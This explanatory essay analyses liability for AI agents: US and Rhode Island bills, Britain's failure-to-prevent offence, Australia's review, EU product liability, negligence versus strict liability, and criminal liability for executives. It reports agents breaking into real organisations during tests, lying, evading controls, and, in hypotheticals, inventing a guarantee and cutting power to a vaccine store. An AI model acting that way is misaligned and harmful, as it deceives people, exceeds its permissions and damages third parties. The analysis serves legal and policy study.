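*Law-Following AI* gives priority to the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law. It doesn't require agents to obey every law, and it would let them take some legal risks. The case for requiring agents to follow the law is strongest in government, where officials' immunity from lawsuits weakens the threat of liability. Anyone who wanted to deploy an agent there might first have to show that it follows the law. The paper leaves open whether private businesses should face the same requirement.

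An agent that respects the law can still get its facts wrong. The Claude models that broke into real organisations during Anthropic's tests had been told that they were in a simulation. An agent that fully respected hacking law might have done the same if it believed the targets were fake, so a design duty of this kind wouldn't replace ordinary precautions such as checking the internet connection.

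### Records and permissions in the AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, would write some precautions into law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the bill covers agents that consumers use to shop and manage their accounts on large online platforms. It would require those platforms to give access to agents that meet certain conditions, and would require the agents' providers to register with the FTC.

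The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a June discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, would require a user to expressly authorise an agent in a way that is "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable". The agent could not pass its authority to another company's agent unless the user specifically agreed. It would also have to keep real-time records of what it does for the user and produce them on request. These duties would have helped in many of the disputes over AI agents, where the main difficulty is establishing what the user asked for and what the agent added.

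However, the draft excuses the agent from producing any records that the user has told it to delete, so a dishonest user could order a fraud and then erase the instruction.

The draft also requires the agent to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and to avoid reasonably foreseeable harm to its user. The provider has to take reasonable measures to ensure that its agents comply, and it can't use its terms of service to avoid these duties, because nobody can waive them. A pattern of violations counts against the provider, and each affected user must be counted as a separate violation when any fine is calculated.

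Christina Lee, a law professor whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, calls developers "shadow principals" because they keep influencing an agent after the user starts using it. A developer might set a shopping agent to prefer shops that share revenue with the developer. The draft addresses this by forbidding an agent to benefit itself at its user's expense.

The bill's duty to avoid foreseeable harm protects the user, but not the shop or stranger on the other side of the transaction. Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill doesn't divide the losses when an agent exceeds its authority, for instance by booking a far more expensive hotel than the user expected. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

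### Britain's failure-to-prevent offence

Legislators can also make a lack of precautions a crime. Since 1 September 2025, a large organisation in the UK has been guilty of an offence if an employee, agent, subsidiary or other person providing services for it commits fraud to benefit the organisation or its clients. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that any manager knew about the fraud. The organisation has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none.

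An organisation is large if it meets two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. The offence carries an unlimited fine but no prison sentence.

Suppose the furniture supplier were that large. It would be guilty if a human salesperson invented the ten-year guarantee to win the hotel's order, unless it had reasonable procedures, but it would probably have committed no offence if its AI agent did the same. The company doesn't need a guilty mind, but the person who commits the underlying fraud still does, and the agent is neither a person nor capable of dishonesty in law. A company could therefore reduce its exposure to the offence by replacing its sales staff with agents, without making its sales practices more honest.

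Parliament could fix this by adding a sentence that treats an agent's false statement as fraud for this purpose only. It would then have to decide which false statements count, since the current law uses dishonesty to distinguish fraud from honest mistakes.

### Australia considers going further

Australia has had a failure-to-prevent offence for foreign bribery since 2024, and it may now create one for AI. After the Medicare incident, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a review with the country's cybersecurity and AI safety agencies. On 10 November 2026, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations.

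Under the eighth, the Attorney-General's Department would consider options for reforming the criminal law. One option, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is a standalone offence that would apply if an AI model engaged in "harmful conduct" and its developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Another is criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation. The government could adopt both.

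This wording avoids the British problem because it starts from what the model did, so nobody has to have committed fraud or intended to enter a computer. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". But "harmful conduct" is very broad for a criminal offence and could include a chatbot's bad medical advice as well as a break-in. The option also covers only the model's developer, so it would miss a facilities firm that carelessly connected someone else's agent to a refrigeration system.

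PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* gives two reasons for concentrating on developers: they have "the greatest visibility of their models' capabilities, behaviours and emerging risks", and the market rewards them for building more capable systems quickly. The review says regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety. It also recommends that the government consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour.

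None of this is law yet. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese didn't directly answer when reporters asked whether the new rules would have covered the June incident. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argues that the people in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable because it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". Britain's fraud offence has this weakness because it relies on fines, although courts can set them as high as they think the case deserves.

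### Where a duty of care could fail

A duty to prevent foreseeable harm doesn't cover harm of a completely new kind. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover fell into a vat of extremely hot liquid at an English factory. It made no dangerous splash, but a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a worker, because the cover had reacted in a way that nobody had known was possible. The Court of Appeal held that the employer wasn't liable. An agent could cause harm that is just as new, and the victim's claim against the developer would fail for the same reason.

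Herbosch thinks the difficulty is smaller than it looks and that tort law needs only targeted refinements. He is probably right about most of the harms that agents have caused so far. Agents are now known to lie, break into systems and evade controls, and PM&C says more incidents are likely. A developer that releases an agent today can't claim that break-ins in general are surprising, even if a particular one is.

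Judges and juries may also struggle to assess a developer's precautions. They already decide whether surgeons and aircraft designers were careful, with help from expert witnesses. AI is harder in one respect, because a case may reach trial years after the developer withdrew the model, when its safeguards look primitive. People also tend to find accidents predictable once they have happened. In an experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), about a quarter of participants who judged the risk in advance thought a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, compared with more than half of those who were told that a flood had occurred.

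Published standards would help with both problems, because a court could compare the developer's conduct with what experts recommended at the time. The AI AGENT Act would go further and presume that a provider certified by an independent body had complied with its duties. The other side could rebut that presumption. The draft also bars any certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform.

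Certification raises a third objection, that developers will use paperwork to avoid liability. A company can commission a long risk assessment and show it to the court after an accident. But the defence depends on whether the precautions were reasonable, not just whether they were documented. In 2018, a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small British refurbishment company, of failing to prevent bribery, even though the company pointed to its general policies on honest dealing and the anti-bribery clauses in its contracts.

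A written assessment may even count against a careful company. The economist Kip Viscusi (2000) found that mock jurors punished carmakers more severely if they had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save, although Hand's formula requires roughly that. If companies respond by writing less down, courts and regulators will learn less. The Australian review therefore proposes that the government explore protections for developers that report incidents and near misses. Such protections should cover the act of reporting but still allow claims over the underlying carelessness, or developers could use them to avoid liability for it. Albanese's government is also considering whether to require developers to allow independent evaluations, which would be harder to fake than a company's own assessment.

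### What deployers and users still owe

A developer's duty doesn't remove anyone else's. In the cold-storage case, the facilities firm chose to let the agent control the cooling, when it could have limited the agent to the lights and office heating. Davis Wright Tremaine advises businesses to list every agent they use and what each one can reach, give each agent only the access it needs, and keep meaningful human oversight. It also recommends contracts with suppliers that cover security, logging, incident reports and liability. A contract can determine which company finally pays, but it can't take away the wholesaler's right to sue.

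The cold store could have taken the easiest precaution. It knew that the room contained vaccines, which the developer couldn't have known, and an employee could have excluded that room from the agent's control in a few minutes. By Hand's test, the cold store was probably the most careless of the three. Most American states let a court divide damages according to each defendant's share of the fault, so the developer might still have to pay something for leaving out the approval step.

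Consumers owe a lesser duty of care than developers because they know less and have fewer ways to control an agent. They still have to read a clear warning, keep the safeguards switched on and stop an agent they know is causing harm. Someone who runs their own agent has a greater duty than other consumers. Under the draft AI AGENT Act, that person counts as the agent's provider and has to take reasonable measures to keep it within its duties, much like a company that sells one.

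Suppose all three companies in the cold-storage case had been careful. The developer had installed the approval step, the facilities firm had tested it, and the cold store had put the vaccine room off limits, but the agent still found a way to cut the power to the whole floor. If no reasonable precaution would have prevented that, the wholesaler would have no negligence claim against anyone and would have to bear the loss itself.

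## When is strict liability justified?

Under strict liability, the wholesaler could recover the value of its vaccines even though all three companies had been careful. Compensation is one reason to favor strict liability. Economists add that a company that has to pay for every accident its agent causes must consider whether to run the agent at all, as well as how carefully to run it.

### The harm that remains after reasonable care

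In the cold-storage example, $1 million of expected harm a year remained even with the approval step that reasonable care required. Suppose the developer earns $0.6 million a year from the agent after all its costs, and nobody else benefits. Running the agent then leaves society $0.4 million worse off a year.

Under a negligence rule, the developer continues to offer the agent. It has taken reasonable care, so it keeps its $0.6 million and the wholesalers bear the $1 million. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay the $1 million and lose $0.4 million a year, so it would withdraw the agent or look for a cheaper way to make it safe. Both rules give the developer a reason to install the approval step, but only strict liability makes it take into account the harm that remains despite that step.

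This result depends on the developer being able to pay. Suppose the $1 million comes from a 1% chance each year of a $100 million disaster, and the developer is worth only $20 million. It would go bankrupt after paying $20 million, so it expects to pay $200,000 a year. It would keep running the agent, and it wouldn't spend $300,000 on a safeguard that removed the risk.

Strict liability can also lead a developer to shut down a useful agent if other people get much of the benefit. Suppose the agent reduces demand on the electricity grid, which saves other customers $0.7 million a year. The total benefit is now $1.3 million, more than the harm, but the developer still earns only $0.6 million and would shut the agent down.

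In the 1980s, lawsuits drove two of the three American makers of a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough out of the market. The third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. In 1986, Congress set up a scheme, funded by a tax on vaccines, that compensates injured patients without proof of fault.

The user may also be able to prevent the harm more cheaply than the developer. Suppose the cold stores could avoid $0.9 million of the harm by spending $50,000 in total to put their vaccine rooms off limits to the agent. The stores have no reason to do this if the developer pays for every accident. If careless stores have to pay, they will take the precaution, and the agent becomes worth running.

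| Situation | Negligence | Strict liability for the developer | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer earns $0.6 million and the agent causes $1 million of harm | The agent runs and society loses $0.4 million | The agent stops | Strict liability |
| The harm is a rare disaster that would bankrupt the developer | The agent runs and society loses $0.4 million | The same | Neither |
| Other people also gain $0.7 million | The agent runs and society gains $0.3 million | The agent stops | Negligence |
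| Cold stores can prevent $0.9 million of harm for $50,000 | Cold stores take the precaution and society gains $0.45 million | The agent stops, unless careless cold stores have to pay | Negligence, or strict liability that also makes careless users pay |

A stricter rule for agents than for people could increase harm. If agents would cause $1 million of accidents a year and careful human building managers would cause $2 million, a company facing strict liability only for agents could avoid $1 million in claims by hiring the humans. The wholesalers would then lose twice as many vaccines and recover nothing, because the managers would not have been negligent.

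### Did the victim choose the agent?

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) applies this kind of economic analysis to developers, deployers and victims. Much depends on whether the victim chose to rely on the agent. A client who replaces a lawyer with an AI tool can decide how far to trust it, and bearing some of the loss gives the client a reason to check the tool's work. A cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car may not know that the car uses AI, so leaving the loss with the cyclist does not help prevent accidents.

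Herbosch concludes that involuntary victims should have a claim against both the developer and the deployer. The developer should normally be strictly liable because it can best compare the risks with the benefits. The deployer should be liable only for carelessness, but the law should expect more care from a deployer that knows more about the agent's limits. This would give the developer a reason to explain those limits, since a well-informed deployer would bear more of the responsibility.

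The wholesaler is in much the same position as the cyclist if nobody told it that an agent controlled the cooling. Under Herbosch's approach, the wholesaler could recover damages from the developer even if the facilities firm had been careful.

One weakness of this approach is that deployers can also use a risky agent too much, even if they use it carefully. A facilities firm that pays no damages when it uses the agent carefully has little reason to keep it out of buildings where accidents are especially expensive. The developer could charge more for use in those buildings, but only if it can identify them.

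Herbosch regards benefits to outsiders as a more serious complication. Reducing the developer's liability would encourage useful agents, but the loss would fall on victims who can't prevent it. Herbosch therefore suggests that society bear part of the cost through insurance schemes or subsidies. In the electricity grid example, a subsidy of slightly more than $0.4 million a year would keep the agent running while the wholesalers received full compensation.

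### Damage too large for any company to pay

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues for strict liability mainly because of catastrophic risks. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. American law already makes people pay for harm from such "abnormally dangerous" activities, however careful they were. Porcaro (2026) made a similar case after the Hugging Face intrusion in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, arguing that no developer can fully remove the risk to digital infrastructure.

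Courts could adopt this approach without a new statute, but the existing doctrine fits only some agents. A leading American test covers only uncommon activities that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Few companies train frontier models, but so many people use agents that using one probably isn't uncommon. Copying a company's files also isn't obviously physical harm, so Hugging Face might not have had a claim under this test.

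Strict liability alone gives a developer no financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it and its insurers could pay for. In Noema, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation on that scale would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would lose no more money if the damage were even greater.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes punitive damages to make developers pay for catastrophic risks in advance. A court would add these damages to the compensation for a smaller accident that nearly became a catastrophe.

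As a simplified example, suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $100 million. A developer that can pay at most $5 billion expects to pay only $5 million and can ignore the other $95 million. Suppose the agent also has a one in ten chance of shutting down a single hospital's computers, which would reveal the same danger on a smaller scale. Punitive damages of $950 million for the hospital accident would add the missing $95 million to the developer's expected costs (0.1 × $950 million), and the developer could afford to pay them.

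The method fails if the catastrophe comes without any smaller accidents first. Weil concedes this in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, and adds that liability can't easily deal with races between laboratories. If one company's progress pushes its competitors to take more risks, a court couldn't reasonably make the first company pay for what the others do.

Developers might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. The developer in the example could block its agent from hospital networks without changing the behaviour that caused the problem. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and proposes basing the punitive damages largely on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the risk of the catastrophic one. The proposal is sensible in principle, but to apply it a jury would need expert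 evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be lawful. If the hospital lost $10 million, Weil's award would be 95 times that. The Court has sometimes considered harm that could have happened. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that juries may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, and Weil's damages are meant to account for those people.

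Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mainly as a "gap-filler" until regulators can set proper rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem of developers imposing risks on other people. It also doesn't require a regulator to know which precautions work. But a regulator can stop a dangerous release before anyone is hurt, which matters most when the first accident could be catastrophic.

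Weil's framework now moves some way towards regulation. According to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil, it includes compulsory liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. This would give insurers a reason to examine the model in advance.

### Rhode Island's presumption about the agent's mind

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) would have made developers strictly liable if an AI system injured someone through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human had done it. The bill excluded defamation and applied only if neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended the conduct or caused it through negligence.

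If a wrong requires a state of mind, the court would have asked what a person who acted the same way in similar circumstances would have been thinking. If that person would have had the required state of mind, the law would have presumed that the AI system had it too. The developer could have rebutted the presumption with evidence, but not by arguing that AI systems can't have mental states.

The furniture supplier's agent promised the hotel a ten-year guarantee that didn't exist. A salesperson with the same information would have known that the promise was false, so a court could presume that the agent knew. If the supplier had been careful, the developer would have been liable for the agent's deceit even though no human had lied. However, the bill didn't define the "injuries" it covered, so it is unclear whether the hotel could have recovered a purely financial loss.

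Christopher Gilrein of TechNet, a technology industry group, testified to the legislature that the presumption improperly treated AI systems as if they were human (Gilrein, 2026). That criticism would be stronger if the presumption could lead to a prison sentence. In a claim for compensation, it only determines who pays, and the court can apply it without believing that the agent has a mind.

A more serious problem is the bill's defence for agents that met the standard of care expected of a human doing the same job. The defence avoids treating agents more harshly than people, but it would also have applied to claims under existing law. A developer that carelessly left out a cheap safeguard could have escaped liability because its agent behaved as well as a careful human. Herbosch argues that developers need a reason to keep improving their agents even after the agents outperform people.

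An earlier version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), covered only injuries to people who weren't using the model. It also applied only to very large models, such as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and certain models built from them. The 2026 version removed both limits. *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that it failed.

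### Is the AI LEAD Act really strict?

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let victims sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about its product. It would also impose strict liability for an AI system in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", even if the developer had "exercised all possible care".

The bill doesn't define that condition. For careless design, it normally applies the reasonable-alternative test that many states already use. If courts used the same test for the strict liability claim, the claim would add little to negligence. The hotel would still have to identify a better design, and the wholesaler would recover nothing if no feasible design could have prevented the power cut.

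Two other provisions would more clearly help victims of agents. The bill treats "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, so a developer couldn't argue that an agent's surprising conduct was unrelated to the agent's design. The bill also counts financial loss as harm, but it gives the right to sue to "an individual", which may exclude companies such as the wholesaler.

Deployers would usually be liable only if they substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. But if the developer were bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer might have to pay in its place and then try to recover the money. This would partly solve the bankruptcy problem and give deployers a reason to choose developers that can pay.

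PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* page lists the bill as introduced in September 2025 and still in committee. Like the AI AGENT Act, it will lapse in early January unless Congress acts before then. Other proposals are likely to follow. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). EconoTimes (2026) reports in *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* that Democrats are preparing further bills for the new Congress. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but that experts doubt existing American law covers rogue agents.

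### What Europe's new rules leave out

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product. A manufacturer is liable without proof of carelessness if its product is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A company that sells another developer's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer.

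The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when required. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the victim shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

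A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Proving this is harder than showing that its own engineers were careful, and the relevant period lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product. Like negligence law, this defence could still leave the victim of a completely new kind of failure without compensation. Countries can remove the defence for some products.

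Under the directive, only natural persons can recover, and only for death, injury, loss of data or damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes. The wholesaler therefore gets nothing for its vaccines, but a patient who falls ill after receiving a spoiled dose could claim. Someone whose agent wastes their savings cannot claim under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes this point about JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses from an AI agent.

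| | Rhode Island H 8052 | AI LEAD Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of strict liability | Conduct that would be a civil wrong or a crime in a human | An unreasonably dangerous defect | Less safety than people are entitled to expect |
| Important defence | The agent met the human standard of care | A deployer's substantial modification was the sole cause | Nobody could have discovered the defect |
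| Purely financial loss | Unclear | Covered | Not covered |
| Status | Failed in 2026 | In committee | Applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 |

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in other claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

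But the AI Act mainly regulates companies and doesn't give someone like the hotel a general right to compensation. The Product Liability Directive also applies only once a company has put a product on the market or into service, so it probably wouldn't cover an intrusion by a research model during testing. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, wants a new act to cover testing and development. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that members of several parties have similar concerns.

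### Paying for harm without being a criminal

The law can reasonably make a developer pay for spoiled vaccines even if the developer did nothing blameworthy, because it profits from the risk and can spread the cost among its customers. Neither reason justifies sending its chief executive to prison.

*Morissette v. United States* (1952) illustrates the objection to strict liability. Joseph Morissette, a scrap dealer, was hunting deer on an Air Force bombing range in Michigan when he found piles of rusting bomb casings. He openly took three tons of them and sold them at a profit of $84. At his trial for stealing government property, he said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them, but the judge told the jury that this was no defence.

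The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Morissette's conviction. Justice Jackson wrote that the link between crime and intention was "no provincial or transient notion", and the Court refused to assume that Congress had dropped the intent requirement for an offence so close to theft. Morissette did mean to take the casings, whereas an executive whose agent copies another company's files overnight may not have intended any taking.

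Some crimes do not require a guilty mind. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's president after the company shipped adulterated and mislabelled drugs. The prosecution did not have to prove that he knew about the shipments. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, after inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Park, who was fined $250, said he had delegated the problem to staff he trusted. The Court held him responsible because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so.

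These convictions are easier to accept because the penalties were small and the defendants had chosen to run businesses that could poison the public. The rule is also not completely strict, because an executive can raise the defence that they were powerless to prevent the violation. But the same kind of offence can lead to prison. In 2016, a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak, although they had not known that the eggs were contaminated.

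Legislators could create a similar offence for executives who fail to stop their company's agents from accessing computers outside the company. A modest fine would resemble the penalty in *Park*, but a long sentence for hacking would be much closer to what the Court rejected in *Morissette*. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable when agents hack (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). If Congress creates a serious offence without specifying a state of mind, courts will probably require one anyway.

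Ordinary users have no authority over an agent's design, so the reasoning in *Park* gives little support to strict criminal liability for them.

### Open-weight developers, small firms and insurers

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. The developers can't monitor the copies or withdraw them after an accident. Gilrein argued that the Rhode Island bill would discourage such releases by making developers liable for uses they neither knew about nor controlled. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the same warning about strict liability in general.

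The best evidence for this concern comes from medical implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) studied a surge in lawsuits against American companies that supplied plastics to implant makers. Innovation in implants fell sharply, although the suppliers' patenting in plastics didn't change significantly. The suppliers sold general-purpose materials, earned little from implants, and could stop selling to implant makers. A developer that gives its model away earns even less from each use. But a free model can do as much damage as a paid one, so the evidence supports weighing the lost innovation against the harm rather than exempting every open model.

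The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects a hobbyist or a university, but probably not a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers. The size threshold in Rhode Island's 2025 bill would have protected most small developers, whether or not they published their weights.

Small firms are the most likely to go bankrupt after an accident. Exempting them from liability would leave victims unpaid, but making deployers pay in their place, as the AI LEAD Act would, encourages deployers to buy from the largest developers. The EU directive offers a limited compromise by letting a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product agree not to recover its losses from that company. The victim can still claim against either. Kahn adds that strict liability could push AI companies into their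 customers' markets, because a developer that has to pay for what its customers do may prefer to run the business itself and keep the profits.

Insurance could help small firms by turning a rare, ruinous loss into a yearly premium. But insurers set premiums from past accidents, and a new model may behave differently from the last one. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. If Weil's insurance requirement became law, developers couldn't release a model that no insurer would cover, so insurers would in effect decide which models reach the market.

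Congress faced a similar shortage of insurance when it wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. Insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators of large reactors had to buy that cover, the government promised up to $500 million more, and the law capped total liability at the combined amount. A similar arrangement for AI would make victims of a serious accident more likely to receive some compensation. But developers would have no financial reason to prevent damage above the cap. Weil's punitive damages are meant to solve this problem.
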